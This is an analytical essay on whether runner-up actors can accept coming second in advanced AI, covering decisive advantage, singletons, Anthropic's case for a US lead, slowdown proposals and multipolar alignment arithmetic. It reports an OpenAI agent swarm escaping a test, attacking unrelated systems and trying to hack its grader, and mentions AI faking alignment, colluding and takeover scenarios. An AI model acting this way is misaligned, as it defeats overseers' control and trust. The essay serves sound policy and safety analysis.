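# Is it acceptable to come second? Futures in which several actors keep advanced AI

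## What it means to come second in advanced AI

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and many people in industry and government describe the effort as a race. Anyone who is behind has reason to ask what will happen to them if a rival gets there first.

Most argument about the AI race concerns who will win, with less attention to what losing would involve. *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay in Time, lists this as one way AI differs from a classic arms race, since coming second might mean a small loss or a major disaster. An actor that expects a small loss has little reason to gamble with safety to avoid it, while one that expects to be conquered may accept almost any gamble. The stakes also depend on who comes second, because the Chinese government, a laboratory in San Francisco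 and the South Korean government stand to lose quite different things.

### Leads, explosions and singletons

The *leader* is the actor with the most capable AI, and the *runner-up* is the next behind it. Either can be a state, a company or a coalition. An organisation can be both. For example, an American laboratory that trails another American one is a runner-up among companies but part of the leading side among states.

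*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds skilled people. It remains hypothetical, as Segal stresses in *The AI Balance of Power*, and researchers disagree about how soon it could come, if at all. The route that worries runners-up most is an *intelligence explosion*, the very fast progress that results when AI does most of the work of improving AI. According to pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the statistician I. J. Good first discussed the idea in 1965. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

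An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers or users intend. A race to superintelligence may have no human winner, because if the leader's system is misaligned and powerful enough, the leader loses too, and it makes no difference who came first or second.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all its rivals combined. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) by the research organisation Forethought. Military strength is the obvious source of such an advantage, but Forethought considers another, in which the leading economy outgrows all the others without attacking anybody.

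The advantage is a capacity that its holder may leave unused. If the holder does use it, a *singleton* might follow. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. This definition is much wider than one side's victory, which is how people often understand the word. It includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules, and even a moral code that everyone has reason to follow and enforce. If the United States and China founded a world republic together, the result could be a singleton in which nobody had come second.

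### What the runner-up might be left with

Suppose some actor has reached advanced AI first. From the runner-up's side, the possible outcomes run roughly from worst to best:

1. *Destruction or rule.* The leader turns its advantage into conquest, or into a threat so credible that it never has to fight. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from 2024, has this in view when it warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world. A takeover by misaligned AI would leave the runner-up in the same place, with the leader beside it.
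2. *Exclusion.* The leader leaves the runner-up's territory and government alone but keeps advanced AI out of its hands. Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead could stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that bear on its own security. The runner-up might live comfortably by today's standards and still have no say in anything important.
3. *Dependence.* The runner-up uses the leader's AI, perhaps very good AI, on terms that the leader can change.
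4. *Deterrence.* The runner-up has its own AI, weaker than the leader's, and can make an attack or an ultimatum cost more than it would gain.
5. *Near parity.* The gap is too small for either side to exploit, and the next release may reverse the order.

*Meaningful access* to advanced AI is access that is good enough for an actor to defend itself and prosper, and that a rival cannot withdraw at will. Actors have it under deterrence or near parity, but not under dependence, however good the service is. A dependent country "may retain formal sovereignty while losing practical control" over the systems it runs on, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The podcast episode *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* adds that the dominant power may one day want a piece of land, a military base or a resource, and that a customer with no economic leverage could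 do very little about it.

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to run, so nobody can recall a copy that a country has already downloaded. This gives the country more security than depending on access that others can cut off, but nothing obliges the developer to publish the next version. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that countries with open models may still want assured access to frontier AI for a few exceptional capabilities. If those capabilities decide a conflict, the open model lets its users prosper but not defend themselves, and coming second is acceptable only if they can do both.

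The list ranks outcomes by how much the runner-up controls, which is not quite the same as how well its people live. A small country might do better as the customer of a generous leader than as the owner of mediocre AI in an armed standoff. People disagree about whether independence is worth being worse off, and the definition of meaningful access does not resolve that disagreement.

Two more terms describe the world as a whole. In a *monopoly outcome*, a single actor controls advanced AI and others can use it only with that actor's permission. In a *pluralist outcome*, at least two actors keep meaningful access. This is a low bar, since the outcome would still be pluralist if the United States and China stayed near parity for decades while every other country depended on them.

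### Second for a year and second for good

The Soviet Union came second in nuclear weapons. The United States had the bomb from 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. In the four years between, the United States did not use its monopoly to take over the world. It is less clear whether it could have, and readers disagreed about this in an online discussion of Bostrom's book under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One thought that early strikes on Soviet cities, backed by a quickly growing stock of bombs, could have brought world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. We can't test who was right, but the Soviet leadership had to guess at the time. A runner-up in AI would have to make the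 same kind of guess about both the leader's capacity and its intentions.

A lag in AI might turn out to be just as temporary. The case against this depends largely on how fast AI progresses. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts its scenarios by whether automated research drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the technology. If progress levels off, a runner-up that is seven months behind catches up, and the lag makes little difference. But if an intelligence explosion packs a century of progress into five years, seven months equals about twelve years at the old pace. An army with equipment twelve years out of date is at a serious, though perhaps not hopeless, disadvantage. This calculation also assumes that the lag stays at seven months, but the leader's better AI may lengthen it.

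The leader can also make a short lead permanent, for example by disarming its rivals, cutting off their supply of chips or claiming resources that nobody owns yet. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's report for the research organisation RAND, models how a temporary first-mover lead could become economic dominance. In the most extreme case, the leader becomes a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level, that nobody can remove. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop challengers from ever emerging. Being second for a year is therefore tolerable only if the leader can do nothing irreversible in that year.

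### The actors in December 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models.

China has far more AI developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others maintain their own model families. Even the food-delivery company Meituan has one, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. As Gul points out, one or two of these companies could fail badly and China would still be at the frontier, which makes the country a more secure runner-up than any single Chinese company.

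Chinese developers have been seven months behind on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test by the US government's AI standards centre, put that model about six months behind. Press accounts have varied more. In July, Moonshot's new Kimi model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had reset the race overnight. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) discussed Chinese models falling up to nine months behind. A win in one kind of coding is weak evidence of parity, but the swing in coverage within four months is a reason not to treat the present order as fixed.

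Other countries are further behind. Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states have money, researchers and in some cases respectable models, but no developer at the frontier. Segal calls the AI world bipolar and warns that if AI starts to speed up its own development, these middle powers may never catch up. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes a dependency dilemma in which relying on foreign AI exposes a country to exploitation, while holding back from AI leaves it weak. The threat is already real, since a US directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

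The middle powers have some bargaining power because Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials on which the American AI industry depends. Brookings therefore sets them the modest aim of keeping dependence from turning into subordination. Segal notes that companies, not only governments, could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over, say, taxes or content moderation.

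### Whether it can be had, whether it is good, and what to risk

Arguments about coming second often mix up three questions. The first is whether a pluralist outcome, in which several actors keep advanced AI, is achievable. This depends on facts about technology and strategy, such as whether leads compound and whether a weaker party can still deter a stronger one. The second is whether that outcome is desirable, which depends on values and on what several holders of advanced AI would do with it compared with one. The third is how much risk is worth taking to avoid losing, which depends on the answers to the first two and on how likely the attempt to win is to end in disaster.

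People do not always try to bring about the future that appeals to them. Someone may like the idea of a shared future but want their own side to win because they think sharing would be unstable. Someone else may believe that victory for their own side would be the best future but refuse to race for it because they think the race is too dangerous.

Rough estimates help illustrate the second case. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, gives an attempt at sole control by the leading project a one in four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It gives an attempt at a shared outcome a three in four chance. If an outright win for one's own side is worth 1, catastrophe 0, and a shared future *s*, then the bid for sole control is worth at most 1/4, even if one's own side wins whenever catastrophe is avoided. The bid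 for a shared future is worth 3/4 × *s*. On these figures, sole control is the better bet only if *s* is below 1/3, meaning that the actor considers a shared future less than a third as good as winning.

The probabilities are one writer's guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. If both attempts were equally safe, any actor that was certain of winning and even slightly preferred victory to sharing would seek sole control. Much of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous each path is, even among people who prefer the same future.

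Three positions dominate that dispute. The first holds that whoever leads in advanced AI will be able to dictate terms to everyone else, so the side with the better values must get there first. The second holds that no single actor can be trusted with that much power, so several should hold advanced AI independently and keep one another in check. The third holds that the race itself is the main danger, and that the great powers should build superintelligence together or not at all.

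## The case for making sure one side wins

The view that one's own side must win has strong support in Washington. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled ahead in AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). That month, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, for much the same reason, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

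The argument behind such statements has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will decide who has military and economic power.
2. Somebody will lead in it, because nobody can stop everyone from building it.
3. An authoritarian leader would be far worse for the world than a democratic one.
4. Democracies must therefore lead, and by a wide margin.

### Why democracies, and why by so much

The most detailed recent version of this argument is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic expects AI to shift the military balance quickly, because a government that controls a new model could deploy its abilities within weeks. AI also speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would extend to other technologies.

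Anthropic's main example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. Mythos is good evidence that a single model can matter to national security, but a lead of some months in hacking falls far short of the ability to overpower a nuclear state.

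The claim that somebody will lead is partly a forecast about politics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a halt to AI development infeasible. Events in September seemed to support his view, when American executives proposed slowing down and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) are less sure that this settles the matter. Singer thinks China's position may well change once its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

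The moral case depends mostly on the claim about authoritarian leaders. Dictators have always needed people to watch and arrest other people, and this has limited what they can do. Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese state security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data for repression on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. It also cites China's export of such tools to other autocracies.

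The people most exposed to all this live in China, though, and a government can be brutal at home without trying to conquer anyone. The argument therefore also depends on what China would do abroad. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, because a better model doesn't by itself mine the minerals, build the factories or train the units. This is a fair point about AI leads in general, but it isn't very reassuring about China, which has more factories than any other country.

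Anthropic wants a wide lead over China, rather than a narrow one, mostly for safety reasons. It argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also considers Chinese safety practice weaker. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In a US government test, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

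Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies room to set the rules. With that lead, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The safety part of this reasoning would work for any careful leader, so a Chinese strategist who trusted Chinese companies more than American ones could use it to argue for a wide Chinese lead.

### From sprinting to pacing

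Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in 2024 with *The Free World Must Prevail*. He compared superintelligence to the technology gap of the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition routed one of the world's largest armies and lost about 300 soldiers. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive. He also wanted the lead to be large enough that the United States could use some of it to work on safety.

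Aschenbrenner's plan was for the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return it would accept safety rules for superintelligence and limits on its spread. The terms would be good, but China would depend on the United States to keep its promise because it could not enforce it. Aschenbrenner expected China to accept because it would have no better option.

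Two years later, Anthropic's paper was mostly about the means of staying ahead, above all computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, had called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that anyone can control. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that with tighter controls America would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

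Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close anyway by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and *distilling* American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. It wants the US government to close these routes and promote exports of American AI.

Then came the summer of 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He was also worried that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. His September essay therefore called on the industry to slow down in three steps:

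- outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company
- common standards and limits among companies in democracies
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible

Amodei still wanted to keep the American lead, although this looks like a reversal. He argued that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because China would pull ahead if they slowed any further. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the four agreements with Beijing that Amodei considered. A ban on using AI for bioweapons seemed feasible. Testing before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. A speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the US-Soviet arms limitation talks, was barely possible, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon. Meanwhile, he argued, the United States should sell China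 no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and proposed legislation that would include a waiting period before a new model may be used to help build the next one. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also backed three export-control bills and argued that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

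Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In May Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and Epoch AI's index puts it at seven months on average. A seven-month lead would run out before a twelve-month delay ended if China carried on at full speed.

Stricter export controls are supposed to make up the difference, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would just about cover the year or two of caution. But a country that uses its whole lead for caution reaches the dangerous systems at the same time as its rival, in exactly the close race that Anthropic wants to avoid. Each month of lead can be used for safety work or kept as an advantage over China, but not both. The tradeoff is somewhat less severe if Anthropic is right about distillation, because a slower American frontier would give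 Chinese laboratories less to copy.

Critics attacked the September plan from opposite directions. Leavy (2026) called it a gift to China in the title of a piece for UnHerd. China's commerce ministry called it proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei is trying to hold China back while admitting that he will eventually need its cooperation. Amodei could answer that the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union while competing with it. Even so, he is asking China to accept a limit on the pace of development that would keep it in second place, and it is not obvious why China would agree unless it feared the technology as much as he does.

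### What the laboratories stand to gain

Anthropic would profit from many of the policies it recommends. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom Stan also quotes, points out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. A crackdown on distillation would protect its product. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a security threat. Promoting exports of American AI would also promote sales of Claude. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public.

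In Chinese state media, Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would actually slow down and that each only wanted the others to. So far this looks too cynical. Besides Anthropic's six-week delay, OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training its most capable models in September, as Parekh reported. These are modest sacrifices, and investors did not punish Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

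The other side has a financial interest too. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang opposed the slowdown, sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China. Anthropic's argument may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for independent estimates of the American lead and to be careful with claims Anthropic is unusually well placed to make and outsiders struggle to check, such as how much of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from distillation.

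Amodei applies a milder version of the argument to Anthropic. He wants the company to set an example on safety that other companies feel pressed to follow. He thinks this works better from first place, even though being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but he concedes that it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz highlights this concession because a safety-minded company that can do much of its good from second place has a weaker excuse for racing to be first.

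### Staying ahead, overpowering everyone, ruling alone

People who say that democracies must win can mean at least three things, and the runner-up would have good reason to ask which.

Staying ahead means having better AI than the rival, by a little or a lot. The rival may still have meaningful access to advanced AI and enough weapons to deter an attack, so the outcome can be pluralist. A decisive strategic advantage requires a far larger lead, and a singleton requires still more.

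A more modest aim than any of these is to keep any rival from dominating. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic asked for democracies to lead and for authoritarian countries not to achieve global military dominance through AI. The second goal doesn't depend on the first, because a democracy that came second but could still deter the leader would not be dominated.

In *2028*, Anthropic describes its goal as staying ahead. It dislikes the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, and Anthropic expects an ongoing contest for advantage. But its preferred scenario goes further, with an American lead of 12 to 24 months and growing, Chinese AI companies finding customers only in a narrow group of autocracies, and America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deterring aggression. A lead that keeps growing may become decisive even if nobody chose that goal, and the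 Chinese government would have to plan for that possibility whatever Anthropic intended.

Aschenbrenner was more open about wanting a decisive advantage, though he didn't propose that the United States govern China. If the United States could permanently prevent anyone else from building a rival superintelligence, the result would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if China still governed itself.

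### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom's reason for wanting a single highest authority, which he calls a singleton, is different and doesn't depend on democracies being better than dictatorships. When several independent powers exist, each has to arm itself because the others might. Each may also cut corners on a dangerous technology because a rival might get there first, and none can promise restraint that the others can fully trust. They could all be better off if they all stopped, but only a singleton could make them stop. Whoever ran it, a singleton would end wars and arms races between great powers, roughly as a working state ends feuds between families.

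*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) adds that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that a few people could carry it out. If so, civilisation would probably need very effective policing everywhere and a global authority able to make every state cooperate. A world of sovereign powers has no dependable way to provide them.

The drawback of a singleton is that civilisation has no fallback if it goes wrong. When a country becomes a tyranny today, people can flee it and other countries can oppose it and may eventually defeat it, but a tyrannical singleton would leave nowhere to flee to and nobody outside to oppose it. Ending wars would be very valuable, but whether it's worth that risk depends on who runs the singleton and how they can be corrected, so the earlier argument about democracies matters here too.

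Bostrom's argument also gives very little support to racing. The benefit he describes comes from having one authority, and the powers could set one up by treaty. A contest over who founds it may cause the war that the authority was meant to prevent. The argument also gives the runner-up a reason to concede. Someone worried mainly about division might prefer a tolerable rival's singleton to decades of armed competition, though someone who accepts Anthropic's account of the Chinese Communist Party would not.

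### If it is powerful enough to win with

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman turn the assumptions of the race against it in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They grant that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. These are the assumptions that make winning seem so important, and Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from them:

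- *War.* A government that expects a rival to gain the power to overpower it has a strong reason to act first, by sabotage or by force.
- *Loss of control.* A system that can defeat a great power's military could probably also defeat its own developers if it were misaligned, and a race leaves less time to make sure that it isn't.
- *The end of democracy at home.* Whoever controls such a system inside the winning country may no longer need the consent of voters, courts or soldiers.

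If superintelligence is weaker than this, it is less dangerous, but there is also less to gain from winning, and coming second looks more bearable. The case for racing needs a technology that is overwhelming when used against China and manageable in every other respect. Bauschard finds this combination in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI might escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient instruments of the state when he discusses China.

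Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar verdict in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) by weighing costs and benefits. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. This doubt weakens the worry about war, since a rival that can't be dominated has less reason to start one, but their case doesn't need both points to hold fully. The race is extremely dangerous if domination is possible, and the prize is much smaller than supporters of racing claim if it isn't. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at far less risk.

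One reply from defenders of the lead is that an AI able to defeat an enemy may not be able to escape its developers. Very good cyberweapons and drone software might win a war without being able to outwit the people who run them, and even a superintelligent system would be safe if it were aligned. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. But the OpenAI swarm is evidence that developers may lose control of AI before it is powerful enough to win a war. Those agents were nowhere near capable of conquering a country, and they had already attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. However, developers can study failures of this kind while the damage is still small, which is Amodei's main argument for slowing down now.

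A stronger reply is that if the United States holds back and China doesn't, the danger of losing control remains, and managing it falls to a government that Amodei trusts less. He says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Shultz calls this patently untrue of the American companies, and notes that OpenAI had just admitted to six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. Even if Shultz is right, unilateral restraint might achieve little. Katzke and Futerman would say that they aren't proposing unilateral restraint. They see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back than race if it is confident that the other will hold back too. The reply therefore works only if there is no agreement that both sides could verify.

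Anthropic expects a large lead to deter war. It might, once it exists, but the dangerous period comes earlier, while China can still try to prevent that lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work if it believed that US companies were nearing human-level AI. Progress may be too gradual to give China an obvious moment to strike, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would make an open attack on the United States extremely risky. Still, the Treasury Secretary has said publicly that nothing else will matter once one side pulls away, and Chinese planners can draw the same conclusion about an American lead.

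The objection is much weaker against the more limited aim of staying ahead. A lead of a few months gives China little reason to risk a war, and keeping it doesn't require anyone to rush to build superintelligence. But it also allows only a few months of caution and gives the leader no power to dictate terms. A larger lead allows more time for safety but also gives the runner-up more cause for alarm. Anthropic cites the extra time as a reason to want a wide lead and says very little about the runner-up's alarm.

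Lifland (2026), whose *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* appeared the day after Amodei's November essay, treats winning only as a fallback. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. In his view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It should resume only if negotiation fails and China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

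## The case for several independent holders of advanced AI

Some people distrust every possible winner of the AI race, including their own side. They would rather have several holders of advanced AI, each able to survive the others, than stake everything on the skill and character of one. Four arguments support this view, and each needs something different to be true:

1. If one AI system turns out to be misaligned, others may still protect people.
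2. People can learn from a failure and build the next system better.
3. Rivals can stop one another from abusing their power.
4. Losing costs less, so nobody has to rush.

### Governments, companies or trillions of AIs

Versions of the idea differ in who the holders are. In a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge sorts AI futures into two kinds. In *AI monotheism*, one AI improves itself until it far outclasses everything else, and almost nothing matters except whether that AI is aligned. In *AI polytheism*, many AIs compete and trade in some sort of equilibrium. Millidge imagines trillions of them, and admits that people have "no real clue" what such a world would be like.

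*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, is also about AIs rather than countries. The AIs it describes act on their own, seek power and eventually become superintelligent.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on multipolar futures, covers a wider range of possibilities. They run from a single global authority controlling one superintelligent system to a loose network in which people, institutions and AIs cooperate under shared rules. In between are worlds with a few national projects, or with many companies and nonprofits. The essay favours moving towards the network, perhaps one made of specialised AI services that can together do everything, with no general agent in charge.

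An argument that works for trillions of AIs may give little support to a balance between the United States and China, which would have only two main holders, both governments.

### Twenty attempts at alignment instead of one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned with humanity. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will be aligned. They think people are safer with some powerful advocates than with a one in ten chance of a single all-powerful one.

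The population size is unspecified, but 20 systems are enough to show how the argument works. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that all 20 are misaligned is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. The chance that at least one is aligned is therefore about 88%, far higher than the 10% for a single system. But on average only two of the 20 would be aligned, and the chance that most of them are is below one in a million.

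How much the 88% matters therefore depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this number a critical mass but do not specify it. The table shows the chance of reaching various thresholds, first if the 20 systems are independent and then if they are so similar that they all succeed or fail together.

| Aligned systems needed, out of 20 | Chance if independent | Chance if all share one fate |
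|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |
| 11 (a majority) | less than 1 in a million | 10% |

Twenty independent systems are a better bet than one if only four need to be aligned, but a single system is the better bet if five do.

It is unclear whether four aligned AIs could protect anyone from the other sixteen. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people might do the same even where most AIs are misaligned. Millidge expects AIs to band together against any one of them that tries to turn the world into paperclips. But in his example most systems are friendly and only a few are rogue, which is the reverse of the 10% case. The sixteen misaligned systems could also form a coalition and agree to divide up what people own.

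The AIs might also fight one another, with humanity as what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty". They concede that if such conflict is likely enough to persist, gambling on one system could be safer. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that some conflict becomes unavoidable once even one of several AIs has no reason to refrain from seizing power. If each of 20 systems had a 10% chance of having such a reason, about 18 would be expected to lack one.

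The case looks different if alignment mostly works. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. Among 20 independent systems, the chance that at least one is misaligned is then 88%. An aligned majority could probably contain one misaligned system if defence is about as easy as attack. But if one system can do irreparable damage, having 20 is much worse than having one.

This argument is much weaker for a standoff between two great powers than for a world of many AIs. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is only 19% with two systems and 27% with three.

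### How independent the attempts would be

The 10% figure can describe two different situations. Training might be erratic, so that each system has an independent 10% chance of success. Or people might be 90% sure that the methods everyone uses don't work, in which case 20 systems built with those methods have the same 10% chance as one.

The truth could easily lie in between. If there is a 50% chance that a shared strength or flaw makes all 20 systems aligned or all 20 misaligned, and they are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one is aligned falls from 88% to 49%. If the chance of a shared outcome is 90%, it falls to 18%.

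Today's models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

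*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar fine-tuning on human feedback may explain much of this.

Random guessing is a rather unfair baseline, though, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement between models can change drastically with the baseline. These studies also measured knowledge and judgement rather than alignment, and two models can misjudge the same question while pursuing different goals.

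Other reasons to expect shared misalignment are more direct. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a serious failure in one developer's model is evidence that other developers' models may fail in the same way, because the suspected causes, such as rewards that don't quite match what developers want, aren't specific to one company's training. Developers also copy what has worked for others, since a failed training run is very expensive. And if Chinese laboratories distil American models, as Anthropic alleges, their own models may inherit some of the flaws along with the skills.

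Developers could deliberately make their systems more varied, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that one alignment method would then be less likely to work for all of them. Suppose variety makes the 20 systems fully independent but halves each one's chance of being aligned, from 10% to 5%. The chance that at least one is aligned is then 64%, compared with 10% if they all succeed or fail together. Variety is worthwhile at those odds if one aligned system is enough, but a 64% chance would be much worse than relying on a shared method that worked nine times out of ten.

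### Learning from failure

Engineers rarely get a new technology right on the first attempt, and this has been true of alignment too. Few people predicted today's language models, and much of the alignment research that predates them doesn't obviously apply to them. Developers found methods that work tolerably well by experimenting on earlier, weaker models. A misaligned singleton would end that process because nobody could replace it. If several systems have similar power, a bad one may do harm, but people can still build a better successor.

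Independent holders of advanced AI can draw attention to each other's failures. In a small example, Amodei, who runs a rival company, cited the July 2026 escape of the OpenAI agents when he asked the whole industry to slow down.

A single careful developer could also learn from a series of models, as long as none was strong enough to take over. The main benefit of having several developers is that more people look for faults. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that one organisation would spend less on *red-teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) than a whole field would. It adds that the public has often found problems in released models that the developers' tests missed. A reader's comment under the essay suggests that AIs with unrelated designs could check one another, since they seem less likely to collude to deceive people.

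This argument partly conflicts with the previous one. If systems are built alike, a failure in one teaches developers more about the others, but the others are also more likely to fail in the same way. Some similarity is probably useful while systems are weak and failures do little damage. It becomes more dangerous once a simultaneous failure of every system could be irreversible.

People also have to notice failures to learn from them. A misaligned system may fake good behaviour until it is strong enough to stop, and a company with competitors has a motive to keep embarrassing incidents quiet. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers report even minor odd behaviour, such as a model acquiring resources that nobody expected it to need. This would help more with companies hiding incidents than with systems faking good behaviour.

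### Rivals as a check on power

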